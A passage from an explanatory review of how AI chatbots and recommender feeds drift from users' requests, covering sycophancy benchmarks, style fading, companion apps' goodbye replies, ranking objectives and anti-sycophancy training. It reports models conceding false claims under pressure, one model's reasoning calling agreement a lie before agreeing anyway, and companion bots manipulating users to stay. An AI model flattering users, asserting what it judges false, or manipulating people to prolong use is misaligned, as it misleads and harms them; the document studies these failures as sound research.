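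*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested recent commercial models for up to 25 turns, five times as many as in SYCON-Bench. Each conversation began with a question that assumed something false, either a factual mistake or a stereotype. A language model played a confident but mistaken user, reading each reply and choosing one of 24 ways to argue back. The conversation ended when the tested model asserted the false claim as a general truth.

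| Model | Factual mistakes: gave in by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: gave in by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

GPT-5.6 Terra would have had a perfect score on stereotypes in a five-turn test. The figures for factual mistakes include the 2% to 8% of questions where the model never gave the correct answer in the first place. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, which may have affected its own result.

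The chance of giving in fell as the conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 gave in on 42 of the 100 factual questions within five turns. If it had given in in the same proportion of the remaining conversations every five turns, about 7 would have lasted to the end, but 26 did. The most likely reason is that some facts are easier to argue a model out of than others, so the conversations that remain are mostly about the harder ones. Extrapolating the failure rate from a short test would therefore overestimate later failures.

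Each conversation stopped at the first complete failure, so these percentages could only rise with length, and they don't measure how often a model would have recovered. But Tang and colleagues found that models which resisted better were also more likely to return to the correct position after a partial concession.

The model's position weakened most often when the user appealed to emotion, on 44.3% of those turns compared with 20% to 26% for other approaches. When the researchers replaced the adaptive user with SYCON-Bench's fixed messages, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 20% of the factual questions by turn 5, down from 50% with the adaptive user. An audit with a fixed script is easier to repeat, but it may miss many of the cases where a persistent person could get the model to give in.

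The experiment also provides evidence about why the models gave in, because some of them write out their reasoning before they reply. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro held to the correct explanation, that the lights detect metal, until turn 12. Its reasoning on that turn described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply agreed with the user and left the correction out. Across the four models with readable reasoning, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the failures examined. Written reasoning isn't a complete record of how a model reaches its reply. Still, the models evidently had the correct answer in these cases, so better memory alone would be unlikely to prevent such failures.

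The conversations that Pulipaka and colleagues designed are closer to ordinary use than twenty-five turns of continuous argument. Each has five user messages and five replies, and the simulated user might mention a worry, repeat a request or cite their own experience. Of the eight models tested, Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic, failing in 26.2% of conversations. GPT-6-Astra failed in 27.4%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst, failed in 64.4%. The most common fault was giving in to pressure.

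The researchers wrote two versions of every scenario and, where only one made an earlier test model fail, kept that one, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models fail in daily life. No model broke the rule about accepting new evidence, which may mean that current models update well or that the scenarios weren't hard enough to make them break it.

The paper reports that sycophancy builds up over a conversation, since 94% of the failures its judge cited came after the first reply. But four of the five replies come after the first, so 80% of the failures would fall there even if they were spread evenly. The simulated users also pressed harder as the conversation went on. The result could therefore reflect a gradual build-up, but it could also reflect a constant weakness in the model combined with the users' greater pressure later on.

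A standing instruction to put accuracy first, placed before the conversation, reduced sycophancy in all eight models. GPT-6-Astra's failure rate fell to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's to 7.4%. The models could therefore hold their positions for five replies, and a clear instruction at the start remained effective throughout. The instruction also made the models colder. In separate conversations that tested whether the model responded properly to what users had shared about themselves, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A longer instruction to be both accurate and warm avoided this in the four models tested with it, though the researchers had tuned its wording against their own scoring rules.

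### Being asked to think again

Models sometimes change their answers for reasons that have little to do with the user's opinion. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) examines scaffolding, the feedback loops and checkpoints that developers build around a model so that it can work as an agent. Jittham asked six older models whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or made up. In one condition, the model got only a follow-up asking whether it was sure. In another, the user said the model was wrong and stated the opposite view.

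Depending on the model, 4% to 11% of answers changed after the neutral question, and 15.5% to 34% changed after the contradiction. Pressure therefore had its own effect, but some of what looks like giving in is only inconsistency. A model that is unsure about a review may change its answer whenever anyone asks it to think again. Tests without a neutral follow-up count these changes as agreement.

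Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. Jittham reports that contradiction lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on average, but also that models went from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%, which implies a drop of about 13 points. Accuracy fell by either calculation, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

The claim about agents also goes beyond what the experiment tested, since no model used tools or worked on a long task. A third condition asked models to list reasons for and against their answer and then decide again. This made them somewhat more likely to call a review genuine. No user had said anything about the review, so the change came from repeated reconsideration rather than agreement with a user.

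### Sliding back to the usual manner

People also make requests about style, such as asking a chatbot to skip the sympathy and just list the steps. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, tested how long chatbots follow such requests. They ran 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns each on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, once with instructions for a cold, procedural style, once with instructions for a sarcastic style, and once with no style instruction. An AI judge scored all 90,000 replies on seven-point scales.

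The researchers used the uninstructed runs as a baseline and measured how far each styled reply was from the baseline reply to the same message. The table gives the average distance in points.

| Model | Cold style: early turns | Late turns | Sarcastic style: early turns | Late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 3.80 | 3.65 |
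| GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 2.84 | 1.12 |

The cold and sarcastic styles both faded towards each model's usual manner. Most of the coldness remained, while DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini lost about 60% of their sarcasm. The styles faded more in conversations about money, medicine and mental health than in those about entertainment.

Nobody in the scripts objected to the style, so complaints don't explain why it faded. The models may have lost the instruction, because the system kept only a sliding window of recent text, which could have dropped the instruction or the early replies that followed it. But Gemini kept nearly all of its sarcasm for 100 turns while its coldness faded, which is hard to explain by lost instructions alone. Training probably contributes too, since it gives a model the usual manner it returns to.

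Few people will mind if a chatbot becomes less sarcastic, but the fading is a more serious problem for someone who asked for plain medical information without emotional language, and it was stronger in that kind of conversation. The models were not new when the researchers ran them in April 2026, and the scripted users could not react to a change in tone or repeat the request, as a real person could.

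### Answering a goodbye

A user who writes "I think I'll log off now" is asking the chatbot to let the session end, but a company that earns more from longer sessions has a reason to prolong it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, respond to such messages.

GPT played the user and, after four replies from the companion, sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each of six apps, read them by hand, and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some of these suggested that the user's leaving would hurt the companion, some pressed the user with questions, and others ignored the goodbye.

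These tactics would all tend to lengthen a session, so an engagement objective would favour them, but the replies don't prove that such an objective produced them. The apps' characters are meant to seem attached to the user, and a language model trained on a lot of romantic fiction may write a reluctant farewell even if it was never trained to prolong use. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare versions of the same character before and after a company trained it on session length or return visits.

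The audit also tests only one moment, after a short and friendly exchange, so it can't show whether a companion chatbot makes it easier to leave on the first day than after months of conversation. For someone trying to use an app less, that difference could matter more than any single reply.

### Accounts of real conversations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied people's accounts of their own experiences. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT.

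One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up described much the same problem as the coffee van's owner. ChatGPT approved every suggestion, so the person gave it deliberately bad ideas, and it approved those too. Other people caught the problem by asking a second chatbot, or by noticing that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they reworded a question.

These posts make it plausible that the failures in the tests also happen to real users, but they can't show how often. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to flattery and agreement, and people who are satisfied with their chatbot have little reason to post about it. Readers can also rarely check what the person first asked for, or whether the chatbot was agreeable from the first reply.

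Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation often deliberately sought affirming replies. A chatbot that comforts someone who asked for comfort has not drifted from the request, though it can still do harm if it endorses a false belief.

Recorded conversations would be better evidence than recollections. Jittham cites a 2025 analysis by Anthropic of long conversations with its Claude models, which found that sycophantic patterns accumulated over many exchanges. Such logs can mislead, however, because users choose when to stop. If some conversations were agreeable throughout and others critical throughout, and users left the critical ones sooner, agreeable replies would make up a larger share of the late turns than of the early ones, even though no conversation had changed. Researchers can avoid this by comparing early and late replies within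 each conversation, and by checking whether the user offered new evidence or changed the request in between.

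## Ranking objectives that bring feeds closer to the request

A chatbot's input includes the user's request, but the ranking formula in the bread example leaves it out. A company that wanted its feed to stay close to the request could add it to the formula. It could also rank partly by other evidence of what people want, such as their survey answers or whether they come back. Researchers have tested most of these ideas, but few of the tests ran long enough to measure drift.

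### A term for the request

The simplest change adds one term:

new score = engagement score + λ × r

Here *r* measures how well a video matches the request, from 0 to 1, and λ is the number of points a perfect match earns. The lesson on shaping a loaf has an engagement score of 2.15, and the restaurant argument has 3.78. If *r* is 1 for the lesson and 0 for the argument, the lesson ranks higher once λ exceeds 1.63. At λ = 2, the company would give up to 20 seconds of expected viewing to show a perfect match.

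Most feeds also contain partial matches. Suppose the handbag cake has an engagement score of 3.20 and an *r* of 0.5, because it is baking but not bread.

| λ | Loaf lesson | Handbag cake | Restaurant argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.15 | 3.20 | **3.78** |
| 1.5 | 3.65 | **3.95** | 3.78 |
| 2.5 | **4.65** | 4.45 | 3.78 |

A company that compared only the loaf and the argument might set λ at 1.7 and fill the feed with cake videos, because the lesson ranks above the cake only when λ is above 2.10. The weight also has to change with the engagement predictions. After the person watched one argument for fifty seconds, the next one scored 4.28, which raised the λ needed to outrank it from 1.63 to 2.13.

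Setting λ very high could give fifty recipes to someone who wanted two. At 2.5, even a dull bread video with an engagement score of 1.30 outranks the argument. The company could reduce λ after each bread video, but then it would have to guess when the person has had enough.

Computing *r* requires neither surveys nor a viewing history, because a language model can compare the words of a request with a description of each video, including videos nobody has watched yet. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) aims for this kind of control through natural-language requests. A study that used values instead of topics provides more detailed evidence on letting users set the weights.

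### Weights that users set themselves

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, re-ranked people's X feeds using the 19 values in Schwartz's psychological theory, which include caring, tradition, wealth and pleasure. GPT-4o rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1. A post's score is the sum of each rating times the user's weight for that value. For someone who sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and the other values to 0, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for wealth scores 4 − 1 = 3.

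GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, slightly less than a typical annotator's (1.07). The formula did not use engagement, but all the posts came from X's "For You" feed, so X's engagement ranking had already selected them.

Participants saw two unlabelled versions of their feed side by side, one in X's order and one re-ranked, and had to say which was which. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first experiment, the researchers re-ranked by a single value that mattered to the participant, and the 141 participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials. In the second, 250 people set the weight of each value themselves. Those who changed one value recognised their re-ranked feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed more than one did so 61.5% of the time.

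The new order was almost unrelated to X's. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged 0.06, so only about 53% of pairs of posts were in the same order in both feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking does not reflect the values users want to see. That is a fair description of how X ordered these posts, but the comparison doesn't show whether X's earlier selection of posts reflected users' values. A study in *PNAS* reported by Stanford University (2026) addressed this question and found that X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them.

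The experiments tested whether people could recognise the feed they had asked for, not whether they enjoyed it more or how long they would use it, so any loss of engagement is unknown. Each trial also re-ranked one batch of posts only once, so the results show an improvement in a single ranking, not over a session. Epstein, a researcher on the *PNAS* study, told Stanford that re-ranking by stated values could produce feeds that do little more than echo people's tastes. Pandey and Milli give a similar warning about the feed they and their colleagues simulated from Twitter users' answers.

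### Predicting what people would say in a survey

A platform can also ask people directly, for example by putting the question "Was this worth your time?" under a video. YouTube has long used survey answers to match viewers' satisfaction, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (2024), but this doesn't show how much weight YouTube gives those answers.

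Few people answer such surveys, so a company would train a model on the answers it has to predict what everyone else would say. The prediction then becomes another term in the score. If the predicted chance of a "yes" is 80% for the loaf lesson and 40% for the argument, the lesson ranks higher once the weight on this term exceeds 1.63/0.4, or about 4.1.

The people who answer the survey may not be typical. Suppose 1,000 people watch the argument, and 400 of them think it was worth their time. If 2% of the satisfied viewers and 1% of the dissatisfied ones answer, the company gets eight yeses and six noes, and it estimates satisfaction at 57% instead of 40%. Counting each "no" twice would correct this, but the company doesn't know the two response rates because it can't observe the satisfaction of people who don't answer. It can adjust for things it does know, such as age or how often someone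 visits, but that removes the bias only if satisfied and dissatisfied people who match on those traits are equally likely to respond.

The model can also reproduce the problem it was meant to solve. If it predicts survey answers mainly from viewing time, it will predict high satisfaction for videos that people watch to the end and regret. The survey therefore has to include plenty of videos that held people's attention, and the model needs information about the content as well as the viewer's behaviour.

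Survey answers may be less affected by the ranking than clicks are. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular posts, with the same ten posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place reduced the odds that people would choose it by about 40%, but did not significantly change how relevant they said it was. A company that learns from clicks is therefore learning partly from its own earlier rankings.

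A common objection is that survey answers describe the person someone would like to be. The young adults in the study by Kim and colleagues, for instance, favoured reliable news when asked but not when scrolling. A field experiment in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the objection some support. It added news from credible outlets, matched to participants' interests, to one group's feeds, and that group later reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.068 standard deviations.

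This is a good reason to distrust general questions about what people would like to see. It is a weaker objection to asking about a video someone has just watched, because they are reporting on an experience rather than making a resolution. Reflection also doesn't always make people more high-minded. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* raised the possibility that users would still prefer hostile posts after thinking about it, and the simulated feed still included attacks on the other political side.

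With some requests, the user wants the platform to follow what they aspire to watch. Someone who has asked for no sports betting may honestly say, right after an exciting betting clip, that it was worth watching. If the platform asked the next morning instead, their answer would probably be closer to the request.

The survey's wording also matters. "Was this worth your time?" measures satisfaction, and a viewer who came for bread videos may think a funny argument was worth the time. To measure drift, the company would have to ask whether the feed was still showing what the person came for. The public evidence for survey-based ranking doesn't cover drift. The simulated Twitter feed, for example, re-ranked each person's tweets only once.

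### Learning from whether people come back

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses return visits, which require no survey, to separate what people value from what they consume on impulse. The title refers to a distinction in psychology between fast, impulsive decisions (System 1) and slow, deliberate ones (System 2). These correspond to the two selves in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

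Their method assumes that both kinds of content bring people back, but that the pull of impulsive content fades sooner. Each past session adds the following amount to the rate at which a person visits:

a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)

Here *t* is the time since the session, a₁ is the average number of extra visits it triggers through impulse, and a₂ is the average number it triggers through real value. The impulse effect fades at rate b₁, and the value effect fades more slowly, at rate b₂. Statisticians call this kind of model a Hawkes process.

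Suppose time is in days, b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1. An evening of bread videos has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4, and an evening of restaurant arguments has the reverse. Each evening directly triggers half an extra visit on average, but at different times:

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after bread | Extra visits per day after arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| 1 day | 0.15 | 0.07 |
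| 2 days | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A company that looked only at the next few hours would prefer the arguments. After about eleven hours, the bread has the stronger pull. The method estimates the combination of impulsive and deliberate tastes that best explains when a person visited, then ranks items by the deliberate tastes alone. Under certain conditions, enough data from this process will provably reveal both sets of tastes.

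In simulations, the method gave users the greatest benefit possible. Ranking by the two tastes combined, which stood in for ranking by engagement, gave little more than half that benefit once the tastes conflicted even slightly. But the simulated visits came from the same equations the method assumes, so this result shows that the method works if people behave as the model describes. The method also needs a lot of data. In the experiment that varied how fast the effects fade, one simulated user had about a million sessions, which would take someone who opened an app ten times a day 280 years to produce. The method learns about each user separately, so a practical version would probably have to pool data from many people.

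The most serious objection is that people also return out of habit. Someone who opens an app every morning without thinking feels a pull that doesn't fade, and the method would count that pull as value. When Agarwal and colleagues made both effects fade at the same rate, the method could no longer tell the two kinds of taste apart. They leave long-term addiction out of the model and acknowledge that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their goals. They reply that earlier studies suggest value and long-term retention tend to go together, so return visits should at least be a better guide than engagement.

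That defence is reasonable for a large group of users, but it doesn't help someone trying to stop gambling, since every relapse would count in favour of betting videos. A company could check whether people return out of habit by asking a sample of returning users if they had meant to open the app, or by switching off notifications for a random group. It should also avoid making visits the goal, because the paper warns that a platform could increase daily users by making sessions more impulsive.

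Even when habit plays no part, a return visit is weak evidence that a person got what they asked for. Someone who came for posts about bread but enjoyed the arguments in the feed may return just as soon as someone who found the bread posts. The simulations also scored one set of ten recommended items at a time, so they show a better choice of items but don't show whether drift decreases over a session.

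### Penalising changes in taste

Among the proposed objectives, the one that deals most directly with change over time comes from Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender that plans many steps ahead has a reason to change what people like, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. The researchers' answer is to value each recommendation in three ways:

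value = worth to the user now + worth by their starting tastes + worth by their "natural" tastes

A person's natural tastes are those they would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. Suppose a month of restaurant arguments has raised someone's enjoyment of them from 1 to 4, while a random feed would have left it at 1. Their enjoyment of bread lessons stays at 3 throughout. The argument ranks higher by present enjoyment, 4 to 3, but the bread lesson ranks higher under the new objective, 9 to 6.

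Nobody can observe the tastes a person would have had, so the method estimates them. It trains a model on records of what people were shown and what they chose, and the model infers how their tastes changed. The company can then test a new recommender on simulated users before any real person sees it. This works only if the company has a roughly correct theory of how tastes lead to choices.

The researchers tested the idea entirely in simulation, using some recommenders trained to maximise engagement over several steps and others that optimised for only the next step.

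| Recommender | Worth by current tastes | Worth by starting tastes | Worth by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Many steps ahead, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Many steps ahead, new objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead for engagement produced the most engagement, but what users ended up watching would have had no value to them judged by their original tastes. The new objective largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by 30%, which the paper calls slight, though few companies would agree. The results were nearly as good when the researchers trained the recommender on estimated rather than true tastes, with scores of 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43.

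The simulation therefore shows less drift over a series of steps, which most tests of other objectives don't try to measure. But this is drift in what users like, measured from inferred tastes rather than from a request. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulated users so that the recommender would benefit from changing their tastes, and the effect on a real platform could be much smaller.

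The penalty can also block changes that people would welcome. Someone who searched for simple bread recipes and gradually came to love focaccia has moved away from their starting tastes, and a random feed might never have shown them focaccia. The researchers acknowledge that nobody wants a system that keeps tastes fixed. A company could avoid some of this problem by measuring change from the user's request instead of from inferred tastes, so that the penalty applied only where the user had said what they wanted.

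### Filtering without changing the objective

Users can rearrange a platform's recommendations with a browser extension, without waiting for the platform to change its formula. In the 2026 conference paper *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak tested whether rearranging YouTube's recommendations would also change what it recommended next.

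The study set up 18 conditions with 1,000 sock-puppet accounts in each. Each account first watched about 100 videos, of which none, a quarter or half were harmful, meaning violent, sexual or hateful. It then went through 30 rounds of recommendations, either on YouTube's homepage or in the "Up Next" list. In some conditions, software ranked the videos most likely to be harmful last. In others, it replaced harmful videos with randomly chosen harmless ones. The account then picked a video, with a higher chance of picking one near the top, and the video was added to its history.

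YouTube's objective stayed the same throughout. The researchers measured the share of harmful videos in its recommendations before the software rearranged them, so any improvement had to come from the change in what the accounts watched. The table shows the percentage-point change in that share on the homepage over the 30 rounds.

| Harmful videos in the account's history | No filter | Harmful videos moved down |
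|---|---|---|
| None | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| A quarter | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| Half | −1.7 | −3.1 |

The first row shows the clearest drift. Accounts that had watched nothing harmful got more harmful recommendations over time, and ranking those videos lower prevented about two thirds of the increase. Across both parts of YouTube, the final harmful share was 4.16% with a filter and 4.70% without one, a small but reliable difference. Up Next had very little harmful content to begin with, and filtering did not significantly affect how that amount changed over the 30 rounds. Filtering also had no significant effect within any single category of harm.

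Moving videos down worked better than replacing them. Li and colleagues suggest that random replacements made YouTube's estimate of the viewer's interests less accurate. Another possible reason is that the software replaced only videos it rated at least 80% likely to be harmful, whereas the other method sorted every video by that likelihood and so also moved down some rated below 80%.

The experiment provides unusually direct evidence that an outside filter can reduce drift over a series of steps, but its viewers were simulated and its classifier read only titles and descriptions. Avoiding harmful videos is also a much broader aim than most requests. A filter for bread videos would have a harder task, because it can only reorder the videos YouTube recommends, which may not include any about bread.

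### Experiments with real users

The largest recent field experiments reranked people's real feeds, mainly to reduce political hostility. They show what happens to the time users spend and their enjoyment when a feed stops ranking purely by engagement.

Stray and colleagues followed 9,386 Americans for six months around the 2024 presidential election. A browser extension altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X in one of five ways, or left them unchanged. Two versions moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Of the other three, one replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, one replaced them with posts likely to interest both sides, and one added news.

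The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier experiment re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 people and reduced the gap by 2.1 points in ten days, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

Averaged over the five versions, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The researchers conclude that platforms can't assume every departure from their current ranking will reduce the time people spend on them. That seems right, though spending more time on X isn't necessarily better, as the model by Kleinberg and colleagues shows.

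People reported a slightly worse experience overall, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from the versions that added news or challenged stereotypes. Both brought in posts from accounts people didn't follow, and the researchers suggest that these posts may have displaced ones people valued. The version that moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down had no significant effect on experience. Changing the order of posts may therefore be less unpopular than changing which posts appear, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

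Researchers had more control over the feed in another experiment because it used Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own rankings. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), William Brady and colleagues assigned each of 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another by time. The third limited the influence of people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones.

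Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The third feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not hold elsewhere, but it is still good evidence that people can prefer a feed with somewhat lower predicted engagement.

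Stray and colleagues say users generally take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so their six-month experiment probably captured lasting effects, but the eight-week Bluesky experiment may have been too short. Neither experiment measured how well a feed followed a request. The researchers chose constructive posts and news as aims, and the participants hadn't asked for either. A feed can become calmer while moving further from what a particular person wants. For example, most of these rankings would have given a worse feed to someone who asked for heated political debate.

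Stray and colleagues logged 196 million items that people saw in their feeds. A similar experiment could measure drift if its extension also asked people what they were looking for when they opened the app. Researchers could then compare the first posts of each session with the last, and see whether any of the rankings stayed closer to what people said they were looking for.

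## Training objectives that keep a language model on the user's request

To keep a chatbot critical of the coffee van plan through fifteen objections, developers need a reward that still favours the owner's original request at the end. Blank and colleagues found that DPO can pass on sycophancy through examples that contain none, so removing flattering answers from the training data is not enough. Researchers have therefore changed the reward, some by rewarding agreement less and others by judging a reply by what happens after it.

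### Subtracting a measure of sycophancy

If a reward model overvalues agreement, developers can subtract a penalty from the scores of sycophantic answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives such a correction, but applying it requires knowing which answers endorse a false claim. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) looked for that information inside the reward model.

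As a reward model reads an answer, it produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Papadatos and Freedman set the weights using about 400 labelled answers, so that sycophantic answers tended to score above zero and others below it. They then changed the reward:

new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

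A probe trained only on questions of opinion learned to penalise all agreement with the user, which would include agreeing that the earth is round. The researchers therefore added questions with known answers and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

To test the new reward, the researchers had a chatbot comment on 300 poems after the user said they liked or disliked each one. The chatbot wrote up to 32 replies for each poem, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the comments depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward, which came from a model called UltraRM, and less under the new one. A poem, like a business plan, has no correct assessment, so this test is closer to the coffee van conversation than most tests of sycophancy.

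A chatbot trained on a second reward model, Starling-RM, was only slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from, and choosing the replies that Starling-RM scored highest reduced sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have been less biased towards agreement because it was trained only on AI-generated preferences, or because it was too small to learn this bias. The penalty reduced sycophancy further with Starling-RM too.

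These experiments used the probe only to choose among finished replies. Training a model against the probe would be a harder test, because the model might learn to flatter in ways the probe doesn't detect.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Unlike the probe, the method in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) needs no labelled examples. It uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec devised in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

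In this version, the respondents are 64 replies that one model writes to the same true-or-false question, after a user has stated an opinion about it. Each reply gives an answer and a predicted percentage, and its reward is the sum of two scores:

information score = ln(share of replies giving this answer / average predicted share)

prediction score = −(distance between the actual shares and this reply's prediction)

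The average is a geometric mean, and the distance is the KL divergence. The training procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then raises the probability of replies whose reward is above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

Suppose the user thinks the statement "Sourdough can rise without packet yeast" is false. Of ten replies, three answer "true" and seven agree with the user. To simplify the arithmetic, assume all ten make the same prediction.

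| Predicted share answering "true" | Information score for "true" | Information score for "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | ln(0.3/0.2) = +0.41 | ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13 |
| 40% | ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.29 | ln(0.7/0.6) = +0.15 |

In the top row, the correct answer gets a higher reward even though most replies gave the other one. A reward for agreeing with the majority would have favored the incorrect answer. In the bottom row, the sycophantic answer gets a higher reward because the predictions in the replies underestimated how many replies would follow the user. The prediction score is the same for all ten replies in each row, about −0.03 in the top row and −0.02 in the bottom one, so it doesn't affect which answer ranks higher here. It is included to make predictions more accurate over the course of training.

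The method relies on the fact that when a model's reasoning leads to "true" in one reply, that is some evidence that it will in other replies too. When its reasoning leads to "false", the model lacks this evidence, so it will tend to predict too few "true" answers. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that following the user then earns less on average than reporting the reply's own conclusion, provided the group is large enough and certain assumptions hold about how the model forms its answers.

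The proof only compares rewards, so it doesn't guarantee that training will reduce sycophancy. If every reply already follows the user and predicts that the others will too, they all earn zero reward, which gives the model nothing to learn from. The reward also favours the model's beliefs, even if they are false. For example, a model that wrongly treats packet yeast as essential to sourdough could learn to keep saying so when a baker corrects it.

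### Results and ablations

The main experiment trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others. The sycophancy score, which is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes when the user's opinion is added, fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by two percentage points.

To find out which part of the reward was responsible, the researchers ran ablations, retraining the model with parts of the reward removed or replaced. They also trained and tested the model on adapted SYCON-Bench conversations, in which it chose between two answers at each of five turns. The table gives changes from the untrained model, in percentage points except in the last column.

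| Reward | Sycophancy score | Accuracy under pressure | Turn of Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | −19 | +13 | +0.79 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 | +0.47 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 | +0.54 |
| Correct answers, using labels | −18 | +17 | +0.67 |

Without the prediction score, nothing kept the predictions accurate, and training on the true-or-false questions made the model settle on a single answer. The researchers had expected this failure. The bottom row of the sourdough example shows how it can begin.

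The researchers had not expected the prediction score to work almost as well by itself, since it doesn't depend on which answer a reply gives. One possible explanation is that the prompt told the model it would be rewarded for surprisingly common answers, which may have discouraged agreement even when the reward didn't depend on the answer. The researchers didn't test this, so the evidence that the method reduces sycophancy is stronger than the evidence for why it does.

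Experiments with related scoring rules leave it unclear what reduces sycophancy. Peer Truth Serum, which requires no predictions but gives a larger reward for matching another reply on a rare answer, cut the sycophancy score by 15 points. Two versions of Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which have stronger theoretical guarantees for small groups, produced no significant reduction. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers explains the difference, but the prediction score also worked on its own, which counts against that explanation.

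Turn of Flip rose on all five base models, but the increase was statistically significant on only three. On the true-or-false questions, the sycophancy scores of Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 rose by one to three points under the ordinary prompt, too little to distinguish from chance. Each run used a single random seed, and all the models were small.

Turn of Flip is also easier to raise in this test than in the original SYCON-Bench, because a model that always gave the same answer would score very well in two of the three types of conversation. Only the third type, where the correct option varies, would show that the model was doing this.

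When developers have correct answers, a simpler method did at least as well. Training SmolLM3-3B on synthetic examples whose answers ignored the user's opinion cut its sycophancy score to 1%, with about one eightieth of the computation. The Bayesian Truth Serum is therefore most useful for questions nobody has labelled. Many requests for advice are of this kind, but the researchers tested only questions with two possible answers, not written criticism of a plan.

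### Scoring a reply by the turns that follow

Preference training usually scores one reply at a time, which favours an answer that looks complete over a clarifying question, even if the question would prevent several rounds of corrections. This bias may contribute to the premature answers that Laban and Hayashi found when requests arrived in pieces.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, scored replies by simulating what would happen next. After each candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini played the user and the conversation continued for a few turns. The reward was the average over these simulated continuations:

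reward = task success − length penalty + judged interactivity

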